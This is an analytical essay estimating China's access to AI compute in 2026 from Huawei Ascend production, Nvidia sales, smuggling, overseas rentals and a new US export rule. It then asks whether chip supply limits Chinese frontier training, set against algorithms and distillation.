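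Everlyn and colleagues count 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 gigawatts in China. The United States therefore leads by about 2.3 to 1 in data-centre capacity, compared with 11 to 1 in installed AI computing. Chinese data centres hold slower and less efficient chips, and probably give more of their space to ordinary computing. The comparison is rough, because published estimates of Chinese capacity had differed by a factor of 15 before this count.

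### Nvidia chips that China bought legally

Until October 2023, Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. When the second export rule stopped those sales, Nvidia designed the H20. It reaches 296 TFLOPS in FP8, 15 percent of the H100's speed, but has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

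A million H20s count as 44,000 B300-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP) but 500,000 by memory bandwidth. The estimated size of a chip stock that includes many H20s therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

Nvidia chips were still reaching China in 2026. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in the first half of the year, which would come to 30,000 B300-equivalents if all were H20s and nearly 200,000 if all were H200s.

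### H200 sales, approved but apparently not delivered

The H200 was supposed to become the main legal source of computing power for Chinese developers. Washington cleared sales to Chinese buyers after the policy change of 13 January 2026. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

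The H200 is old but still useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that clusters of Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200s in training, so a Chinese laboratory could build an equally capable training cluster for about 50 percent more money. IFP found the two nearly equal for many kinds of inference, although Blackwell leads by up to fivefold on the work that suits it best. Measured by TPP, a million H200s would equal about 290,000 B300-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

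Few or no H200s seem to have arrived in the first half of 2026. A reader commenting on an Asia Society page in about June wrote that none had been delivered to the ten approved Chinese firms and that Beijing had told buyers to hold off. The comment is poor evidence and doesn't cover the second half of the year, but it fits Beijing's policy of pushing companies towards domestic chips. Rhodium Group still lists withdrawing the H200 licences among the measures that would widen the gap in 2027, so it has not ruled out the sales.

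This would mean Beijing, rather than Washington, limited China's supply of H200s for at least part of 2026. American licences can raise China's computing power only as far as the Chinese government lets companies use them.

### Smuggled chips

Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They don't say which chips these are, so the computing power has to be worked out from assumptions:

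- If all were H100s, drawing about 1.4 kilowatts each with their share of the server and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them, or 310,000 B300-equivalents.
- If all were Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each, there would be 750,000, or about 500,000 B300-equivalents.

Either amount is larger than Huawei's 2026 output. However, the 1.5 gigawatts seems to be a total for several years, and the estimate is based largely on private data.

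Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan.

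So the mismatch shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at the price, which is the persuasive part of their argument. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a level they reached only in 2026. General-purpose servers cost much less, while eight B300s alone would cost about $320,000 at Epoch AI's price of $40,000 each.

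They put the value visible in these statistics at at least $11 billion or so in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 accelerators if each server holds eight. Their computing power would be about 65,000 B300-equivalents if all the chips were H200s and 220,000 if all were B300s. The true figure could be lower, since some of the servers may be legal, or higher, since the statistics miss some routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

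### Capacity rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that American officials began mapping this practice in August, after the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the best American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips illegally and also accessing such chips remotely through a company in Thailand.

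SemiAnalysis expected the biggest cluster in Southeast Asia that ByteDance rents from Oracle, an American cloud company, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. At that size, the cluster alone would give ByteDance about as much computing power as all the accelerators Huawei will make this year.

Some Chinese companies may have owned their overseas chips instead of renting them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that in June, officials worried that Chinese firms had acquired Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries, and that Washington issued new guidance to stop the practice.

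Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States itself and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. This is hard to prevent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so export law gives officials little power over it. Carnegie also suggests that the US government may have left cloud access open on purpose, because renting keeps Chinese customers dependent on American companies and lets the government see what those customers are doing and cut off their access later.

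These counts exclude the chips that other companies use to run Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can offer the models to customers. At least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). DeepSeek can reach foreign users without supplying the computing power itself, which leaves more of its own chips for training and for users in China.

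### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

The AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent of that would come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from domestically produced Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China. The forecast leaves out rented capacity, because China doesn't own it.

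The table compares these shares with the evidence so far. The Ascend range runs from 1.15 million chips, the lower production scenario, to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. The range for smuggled chips comes from the trade data calculation above.

| Source | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 190,000 | Apparently none by mid-year |
| Huawei Ascends | 80,000 | 190,000–260,000 |
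| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad | 50,000 | 65,000–220,000, smuggled chips only |
| Total | 320,000 | 255,000–480,000 |

The forecast total may turn out to be about right, but with a different mix of chips. The forecast included roughly 650,000 H200s, and more Ascends and smuggled chips than expected seem to have taken their place. The comparison for Ascends is slightly unfair because many of the 910Cs in Huawei's 2026 output probably contain logic dies from TSMC, and Grunewald would have counted those with the Ascends made abroad. Without any 910Cs, Huawei's output comes to at most 160,000 B300-equivalents, which is still twice the forecast.

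Grunewald, like Patel and colleagues, expected the memory shortage to hold Huawei back more than it did. Late H200 deliveries could still raise the total, as could chips from Cambricon and other Chinese makers, which the table leaves out.

### The American rule of 19 November 2026

In August, it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security could regulate cloud computing, since its powers concern the movement of goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those powers. The new rule doesn't rely on that bill. It controls the chips in a data centre according to who uses them, rather than controlling the rental service.

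Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two changes that affect Chinese access:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they are used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever uses them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transaction.

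The headquarters test covers foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through one in Singapore. The exemption for American companies applies only to the list of five countries. An American cloud company could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would seem to need one if it then rented a significant part of that data centre to ByteDance.

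The second change targets smuggling as much as renting. Malaysia and Indonesia are the two countries whose shipments stand out in the trade data. On 23 November, the Commerce Department also added seven firms in Southeast Asia to its list of restricted companies, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had frozen loans for related projects. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*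 (2026), Moonshot expects to take at least a year between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses its overseas access entirely.

If the rule ended all renting, Chinese developers would be left with the chips in China, and the gap in accessible compute would widen from 8.1 to about 11. The effect is likely to be smaller at first. The US government can grant licences, the word "significant" could let small customers keep renting, and data centres in the United States appear to remain open to Chinese tenants. Rhodium Group considers a scenario in which the Trump administration steers Chinese renting towards large American cloud companies instead of ending it. In that scenario, the gap peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

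### What would happen with domestic chips alone

If Chinese developers lose a share s of their accessible compute and America's total stays the same, the gap G becomes:

new gap = G ÷ (1 − s)

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. Losing half of China's computing power would double the gap, so the estimate implies that Rhodium expects these three sources to provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms that year.

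Chips already in China would reduce the effect of a cut-off, because Washington can't take them back. IFP estimates that developers use a chip for frontier training for roughly four years, so a chip delivered in late 2026 would be useful for that until about 2030. But total American computing power keeps growing, and if it doubles every year, a fixed stock of chips in China would halve relative to it each year.

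A simple projection combines the two effects. It assumes that China loses all its rented capacity at the end of 2026 and gets no more foreign accelerators, that American computing power doubles each year, and that no chips wear out. In one case, China makes 1/26 of the computing power that America adds each year, which is Huawei's current ratio to Nvidia. In the other, it makes 1/45, the ratio for chips that use only Chinese memory, including the 950PR.

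| End of year | Gap if China makes 1/26 | Share of China's total from chips installed by 2026 | Gap if China makes 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11 | 100% | 11 |
| 2027 | 15 | 70% | 18 |
| 2028 | 19 | 44% | 25 |
| 2029 | 22 | 25% | 32 |
| 2030 | 24 | 14% | 38 |

The old chips help China most in the first two years. After that, the gap in installed compute approaches the gap in yearly production, and China's position depends almost entirely on what its own factories can make. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. That ratio is between the two in the table.

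The projection overstates China's position in one respect, because Chinese chips are older on average and will leave service sooner. But the gap could also turn out smaller than projected if shortages of memory and electricity stop the American total from doubling every year.

Rhodium Group is more optimistic about China. It projects that, with strict enforcement, the gap will go from 12-fold in 2027 to 17-fold by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, or to 5-fold if it grows fast. On the assumptions in the table, a 5-fold gap in 2030 would require China to make about a fifth as much computing power as America adds over the four years. In Epoch AI's most optimistic memory case, China makes less than a fifth even if Nvidia's output stays flat after 2028. A 5-fold gap is therefore plausible only if American growth slows sharply and China's factories also do better than in that case.

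## Whether chip numbers or chip quality decide access to frontier training

Chinese developers can use about an eighth as much computing power as American ones. Whether that shuts them out of frontier training depends on how much of it one model takes. The case for manufacturing capacity as the real limit runs as follows:

1. Training a frontier model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations.
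2. Slower chips can do the same work if a developer has enough of them.
3. China can't make enough chips for training and for everything else its AI companies do.
4. Manufacturing capacity therefore limits Chinese developers more than the generation of their chips does.

Epoch AI takes this view of Huawei's position today, though it expects the speed of each chip to matter about as much by 2028.

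### How many chips one run needs

The best figure for the number of training operations comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that outsiders' guesses had generally been too high (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

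The number of chips follows from the operations each one can do in the time available:

number of chips = operations ÷ (seconds × utilisation × peak speed)

Take a run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on chips that achieve 30 percent of their peak speed:

- Sustained speed needed: 10^26 ÷ 7.8 million = 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second
- Peak speed needed: 1.29 × 10^19 ÷ 0.3 = 4.29 × 10^19 operations per second
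- Ascend 950DTs needed, at 10^15 each in FP8: about 43,000
- B300s needed, at 4.5 × 10^15 each in FP8: about 9,500

Huawei can supply that many. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 is seven times the number the run needs. At the yields used earlier, the logic dies would take about 2,100 wafers, roughly one day of the advanced capacity that analysts expected SMIC to have by the end of 2026. Memory is harder to get, and the run's chips would need about two months' worth of the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to put into 950DTs this year. If late HBM production limits Huawei to 120,000 950DTs, as in the lower production scenario, one run would need just over a third of them.

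Kaplan's "most" allows for bigger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models of 2026 took more than 10^26 operations. Nesov works through a case where one took 3 × 10^26, and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the company's next large model. Both numbers are for a 16-bit format, in which the Ascend and the B300 probably run at half their FP8 speed.

| Training run (90 days, 30% utilisation) | Ascend 950DTs | Share of 2026 supply | B300s |
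|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in FP8 | 43,000 | 13% | 9,500 |
| 10^26 operations in 16-bit | 86,000 | 27% | 19,000 |
| 3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit | 257,000 | 80% | 57,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 16-bit | 1.29 million | 400% | 286,000 |

If Nesov's guesses are about right, Huawei's 950DTs are more than enough to train an ordinary frontier model of 2026, barely enough for the largest, and far too few for the one after that. Nvidia takes about two and a half weeks to make the 286,000 chips in the last row.

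A Chinese developer may also need more operations than Anthropic for the same result, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers. But a developer that is short of chips can train for longer. With 10,000 950DTs, the run in the first row takes almost 13 months instead of three. The model would work, but competitors would have released better ones by the time it came out.

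### Models trained on Ascend chips

The calculation assumes that tens of thousands of Huawei chips can train one model together at 30 percent utilisation, and the evidence for this is mixed.

The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's, for its R2 model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites the failure as evidence of immature software, but no technical cause has been published, so the hardware could also be responsible.

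Huawei has done better with its own models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a technical report by the company's Pangu team, describes a model with 135 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on 13.2 trillion tokens of text using 8,192 Ascend chips at over 50 percent utilisation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run took roughly 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in Kaplan's statement. If the chips were 910Bs, which *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists at 376 TFLOPS, the run would have lasted about 80 days.

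In that run, every chip had a predictable share of the work. The team divided the model's layers among groups of chips, and each group passed its results to the next. At first the chips were idle 30 percent of the time, waiting. Finer scheduling cut the idle time to 7 percent.

A month later, the same team reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends. Most leading Chinese developers now build models of this kind, which are harder to train because it isn't known in advance which experts each token will go to. The team's first attempts, on 4,000 chips, reached a utilisation of only 18.9 percent. The chips were held back by the traffic between them, a shortage of memory, and an uneven load, since some experts received far more tokens than others.

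The team fixed each of these in software. It separated the traffic between servers from the faster traffic inside them, and scheduled both to overlap with computation. To save memory, it recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and moved others to the server's ordinary memory until the chips needed them. It also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them to spread the load. Utilisation rose to 30 percent, and the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second.

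The team also designed the model to suit the chip. It simulated about 10,000 designs and picked the one that ran fastest on Ascends in training and inference combined. A version with 66 layers instead of 61 would have trained about 13 percent more slowly. Designing for the chip may explain why Huawei's engineers succeeded with their own model but failed with DeepSeek's, which presumably started from a design for Nvidia chips.

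Neither run was close to frontier size. At 30 percent utilisation, 6,000 910Bs would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. The cluster of 43,000 950DTs in the calculation has five times as many chips as the Pangu Ultra cluster and seven times as many as the cluster for the mixture-of-experts model. Blablová and Rahman found in July 2025 that each of Huawei's disclosed runs had used only several thousand chips, while frontier training elsewhere used up to hundreds of thousands.

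In January 2024, the speech and AI company iFlytek announced the first large language model from outside Huawei trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model a year later. Such models were rare. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent had been trained on Western chips. Later, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

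Huawei sells Ascends, so it has an incentive to publish successful training runs and leave out failed ones. Its claim that both models compete with DeepSeek-R1 also comes from its own tests. But the technical detail is specific enough to believe that Ascends can train a large model when the developer designs the model for them. Training on 43,000 Ascends at once is still unproven.

### The case that chip quality decides

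Some engineers would object that a developer can't simply make up for weaker chips by dividing a training run's arithmetic among more of them. The chips also have to hold the model, exchange results constantly and keep running for months, and weak chips are worse at all of this.

Memory is the easiest to quantify. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the weights, the corrections to them and a running record of past corrections. The Chinese developer Z.AI plans 3 trillion parameters for its next flagship model, which would therefore need 48 terabytes before it processes any text. That would fill 500 of Huawei's 96-gigabyte 950DTs or 167 of Nvidia's B300s. One copy of the model would take up eight Huawei cabinets but only three Nvidia racks, so more of the traffic in Huawei's system would have to use the slower links between cabinets.

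A larger cluster also breaks down more often. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 43,000 Huawei chips would stop every 70 minutes and one of 9,500 Nvidia chips about every five hours. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the Huawei cluster would lose about 13 percent of its time and the Nvidia cluster 3 percent.

Software can make these problems worse. Huawei's tools for serving models rewrite large parts of a widely used open-source program but still support only some of the features that program has on Nvidia chips, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

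These weaknesses mostly increase the number of chips a developer needs. Making up for the extra breakdowns takes about 11 percent more Ascends. If utilisation falls from 30 percent to the 18.9 percent of the Pangu team's first attempts, the developer needs 68,000 chips instead of 43,000, which is still only about a fifth of the estimated supply for 2026. Chip quality alone decides access to frontier training only if the run can't be finished at all, as happened to DeepSeek.

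Chip quality also affects how much computing power a given supply of memory can support. The 43,000 Ascends would contain about 4.1 million gigabytes of HBM, compared with 2.7 million for the 9,500 B300s. Huawei's weaker design uses 1.5 times as much HBM, its scarcest part, to do the same work, so part of the apparent memory shortage comes from a lack of good chips to put the memory in.

### What is left after the training run

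On the figures so far, China has enough chips for one frontier training run, or for several. The shortage becomes serious when the same chips also have to do all other work.

The final training run takes a small part of a leading laboratory's computing budget. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations, using 9,500 B300s for 90 days, would cost about $150 million. That is about 1.5 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

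Most of the rest pays for experiments, other models and serving customers. A developer with fewer chips has to cut these first, because the cost of the final run is much the same for everyone. Suppose an American developer has G times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and both train a model that takes a share r of the Chinese developer's total for the year. The American advantage in what is left over is:

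advantage = (G − r) ÷ (1 − r)

The five largest American developers have about ten times the computing power of the five largest Chinese ones (G is about 10). At that ratio, the shortage is much harder on small Chinese developers than on large ones. A Chinese company with 160,000 950DTs, the number DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia, would use about 7 percent of its yearly computing on the run, and a rival with ten times its computing power would have 10.6 times as much left over. A company with 20,000 would use 53 percent, and a rival with ten times its computing power would have 20 times as much left over.

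China's chip shortage probably does the most damage to experiments. Researchers test a new training method many times on small models before using it on a large one. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress in AI to better algorithms, and lists compute for experiments as one source of them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic wants laboratories to publish how they divide their computing between uses, as one of three measures of the pace of development. Such figures would be a better guide to the effect of the shortage than the size of any single training run.

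Reinforcement learning needs a different mix of hardware. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training then favours whatever worked. Much of the time goes into generating the attempts. For this step, called decode, a B300 is worth about two 950DTs instead of four and a half. But Huawei can only use chips with HBM for decode, so the 750,000 950PRs it planned for 2026 are of little help, though they can free better chips by taking over some of the prefill work for customers.

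Companies use the same chips to train models and to serve users. At the rate measured in the CloudMatrix tests, 43,000 Ascend 910Cs could serve about 4 million people at once, and a company that moves them to training for three months gives up that business. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that Chinese laboratories have too little revenue and capital to pay for the computing power they lack.

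Finally, the supply limits how many companies can compete. If China used its entire 2026 supply of 950DTs for training, it could run seven projects of 10^26 operations at once, with none of these chips left for anything else. That supply would fill only one and a half of the 200,000-chip clusters that Liao Heng of HiSilicon expects Chinese laboratories to use. Blablová and Rahman doubted that China's Ascend chips could produce a leading model, mainly because dozens of developers shared them and used many for inference.

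The argument for capacity therefore holds, with one correction. For models the size of most Claude releases, capacity determines how many Chinese companies can train one, how often they can do it, and how much research they can do between training runs, but not whether China can train one at all.

### Concentrating the chips on one project

The Chinese government, or one very large firm, could put most of China's chips into a single project instead of sharing them among dozens of companies. This argument is strong for the training run itself. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips could perform 3.7 × 10^26 operations in FP8 in 90 days. The cluster of 256,000 cards that Huawei says it is deploying could perform 6 × 10^26 in the same time if all the cards are 950DTs and the cluster works at 30 percent utilisation.

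Even a project that used every chip available to Chinese developers would not bring China level with the United States. American developers have access to 8.1 times as much compute, so the project would only match a single American laboratory with about 12 percent of the American total. It would also leave every other Chinese company with no chips to train or serve models.

In practice the project would get less than that. China's stock is a mixture of old Nvidia chips, several generations of Ascend and the products of smaller makers, and much of its other computing power is rented abroad. In a normal training run, all chips finish a step before the next one starts, so the slowest chips hold up the others. A single project would also lose the benefit of having DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI try different ideas. Beijing might accept these drawbacks for a military or intelligence purpose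 that needs one strong model for a few users, but they seem too great for a commercial industry.

### Algorithms and distillation

On a rival view, what developers do with their chips matters more than the chips' number or quality. Anthropic's own disclosure is good evidence for this. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and concludes that the amount of computing predicts progress less well than outsiders expected. He also proposed lowering the threshold for regulating models to 10^25 operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. His statement is more credible because it doesn't obviously serve the company.

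It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's *2028*, published in May, which states that most performance gains have historically come from using more computing power and calls compute the most important ingredient of AI. The two views are compatible if "historically" covers the whole decade and the algorithmic gains are more recent. *2028* also argues, against the rival view, that better algorithms multiply the value of computing power but do not replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments. If so, a developer with ten times the chips finds more improvements and also gets more from each one.

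How far American laboratories can turn their lead in chips into a lead in algorithms depends on how quickly their algorithmic improvements spread. Many reach Chinese developers within months, through published papers, staff who change jobs or the models' answers. Chinese developers also find improvements of their own. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform like a model three or four times its size.

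A better algorithm can let more companies reach a given level of AI without changing who leads. If it makes everyone's chips three times as productive, the American advantage stays the same, but a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations now takes 10^26, and several more Chinese companies could train it. backslashN worries about this wider access because international agreements that limit AI by monitoring large clusters would miss more of the dangerous projects.

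Distillation is a shortcut to the same result. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If each exchange had 5,000 tokens, they would total about a trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text that Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. Training on that much text takes relatively little compute, because the compute-heavy work of teaching Claude to give good answers had already been done on American chips.

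Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of computing, but it relies on a model trained with someone else's computing and can only bring a developer close to that model's level. It also requires access to the model, which American companies have begun to block.

### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

Huawei's chips are four to five years behind Nvidia's, and its output is about three years behind. Chinese models are much closer to American ones. Researchers at DeepSeek estimate that they trail the best American models by three to six months, according to The News International, and Anthropic says in its paper that the American lead is "at least several months". In July 2026, after a series of strong Chinese releases, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the gap was shrinking.

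One reason for the difference is that Chinese companies don't develop their best models on the chips in the comparison. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. We can learn little about a model trained on Nvidia's chips from the lag of Huawei's.

The other reason is that when effective computing (hardware and algorithms together) grows quickly, even a large gap in computing power amounts to a short lag in models. The formula used earlier for chips, L = ln R ÷ ln g, converts the gap (R) into a lag in years (L) if g is the yearly growth in effective computing. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. If hardware has grown at the same rate and accounts for 40 percent of progress, effective computing grows about 32-fold a year (4 to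 the power of 1 ÷ 0.4), and a tenfold gap in computing power amounts to a lag of eight months. If the only growth came from hardware doubling every year, the same gap would take more than three years to make up.

This estimate is rough, because one company's spending is a poor measure of the industry's hardware and the 40 percent figure is a guess. It also assumes that Chinese developers have the same algorithms. But it is close to DeepSeek's internal estimate, from October, that its lag could grow to nine months if American companies cut off distillation completely. Chinese chips can therefore lag by years while Chinese models lag by months, even without help from distillation.

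By late November, several Chinese developers expected to fall further behind. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, its 3-trillion-parameter model, that month. The Business Times reports that the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the new American rule on rented chips could push it into 2027. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At November's rental price, that sum would have paid for almost exactly one training run of 10^26 operations.

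KIberblick calculates that if the loss of overseas computing slows Moonshot to one major release a year, Kimi K4 will not appear until mid-2027. The longer interval would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last one. Each model falls further behind until the company replaces it, so going from six months between releases to twelve adds three months to the average lag.

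These reports cover two different causes. DeepSeek's nine months and the delay Z.AI has already suffered come from distillation, while the effect of losing chips is still a forecast. The sources are anonymous insiders who may want to excuse a late model or persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200. American laboratories also benefit from reports that their safeguards work.

Nearly everyone in the wider debate also has something to gain. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls on chips and distillation. Rhodium Group adds that Anthropic and its allies want to slow frontier development for safety, and think the United States can do so only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and lobbied for permission to sell to China, argued that controls speed up the country's self-reliance and that selling it chips keeps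 it dependent. Chinese officials say the controls are futile, but executives at Chinese laboratories complain of the chip shortage, and Anthropic's paper quotes one who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". That executive has a commercial reason to want the chips, but the remark would be odd if computing power hardly mattered.

Anthropic's paper claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both distillation and Chinese access to American chips. The figures above suggest a lead near the bottom of that range. Blocking distillation would give the United States nine months, by DeepSeek's estimate. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap in computing power in 2027, which would add a little over two months at 32-fold growth a year. A two-year lead would require something more, such as American laboratories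 using their extra chips to find better algorithms and keeping them secret.
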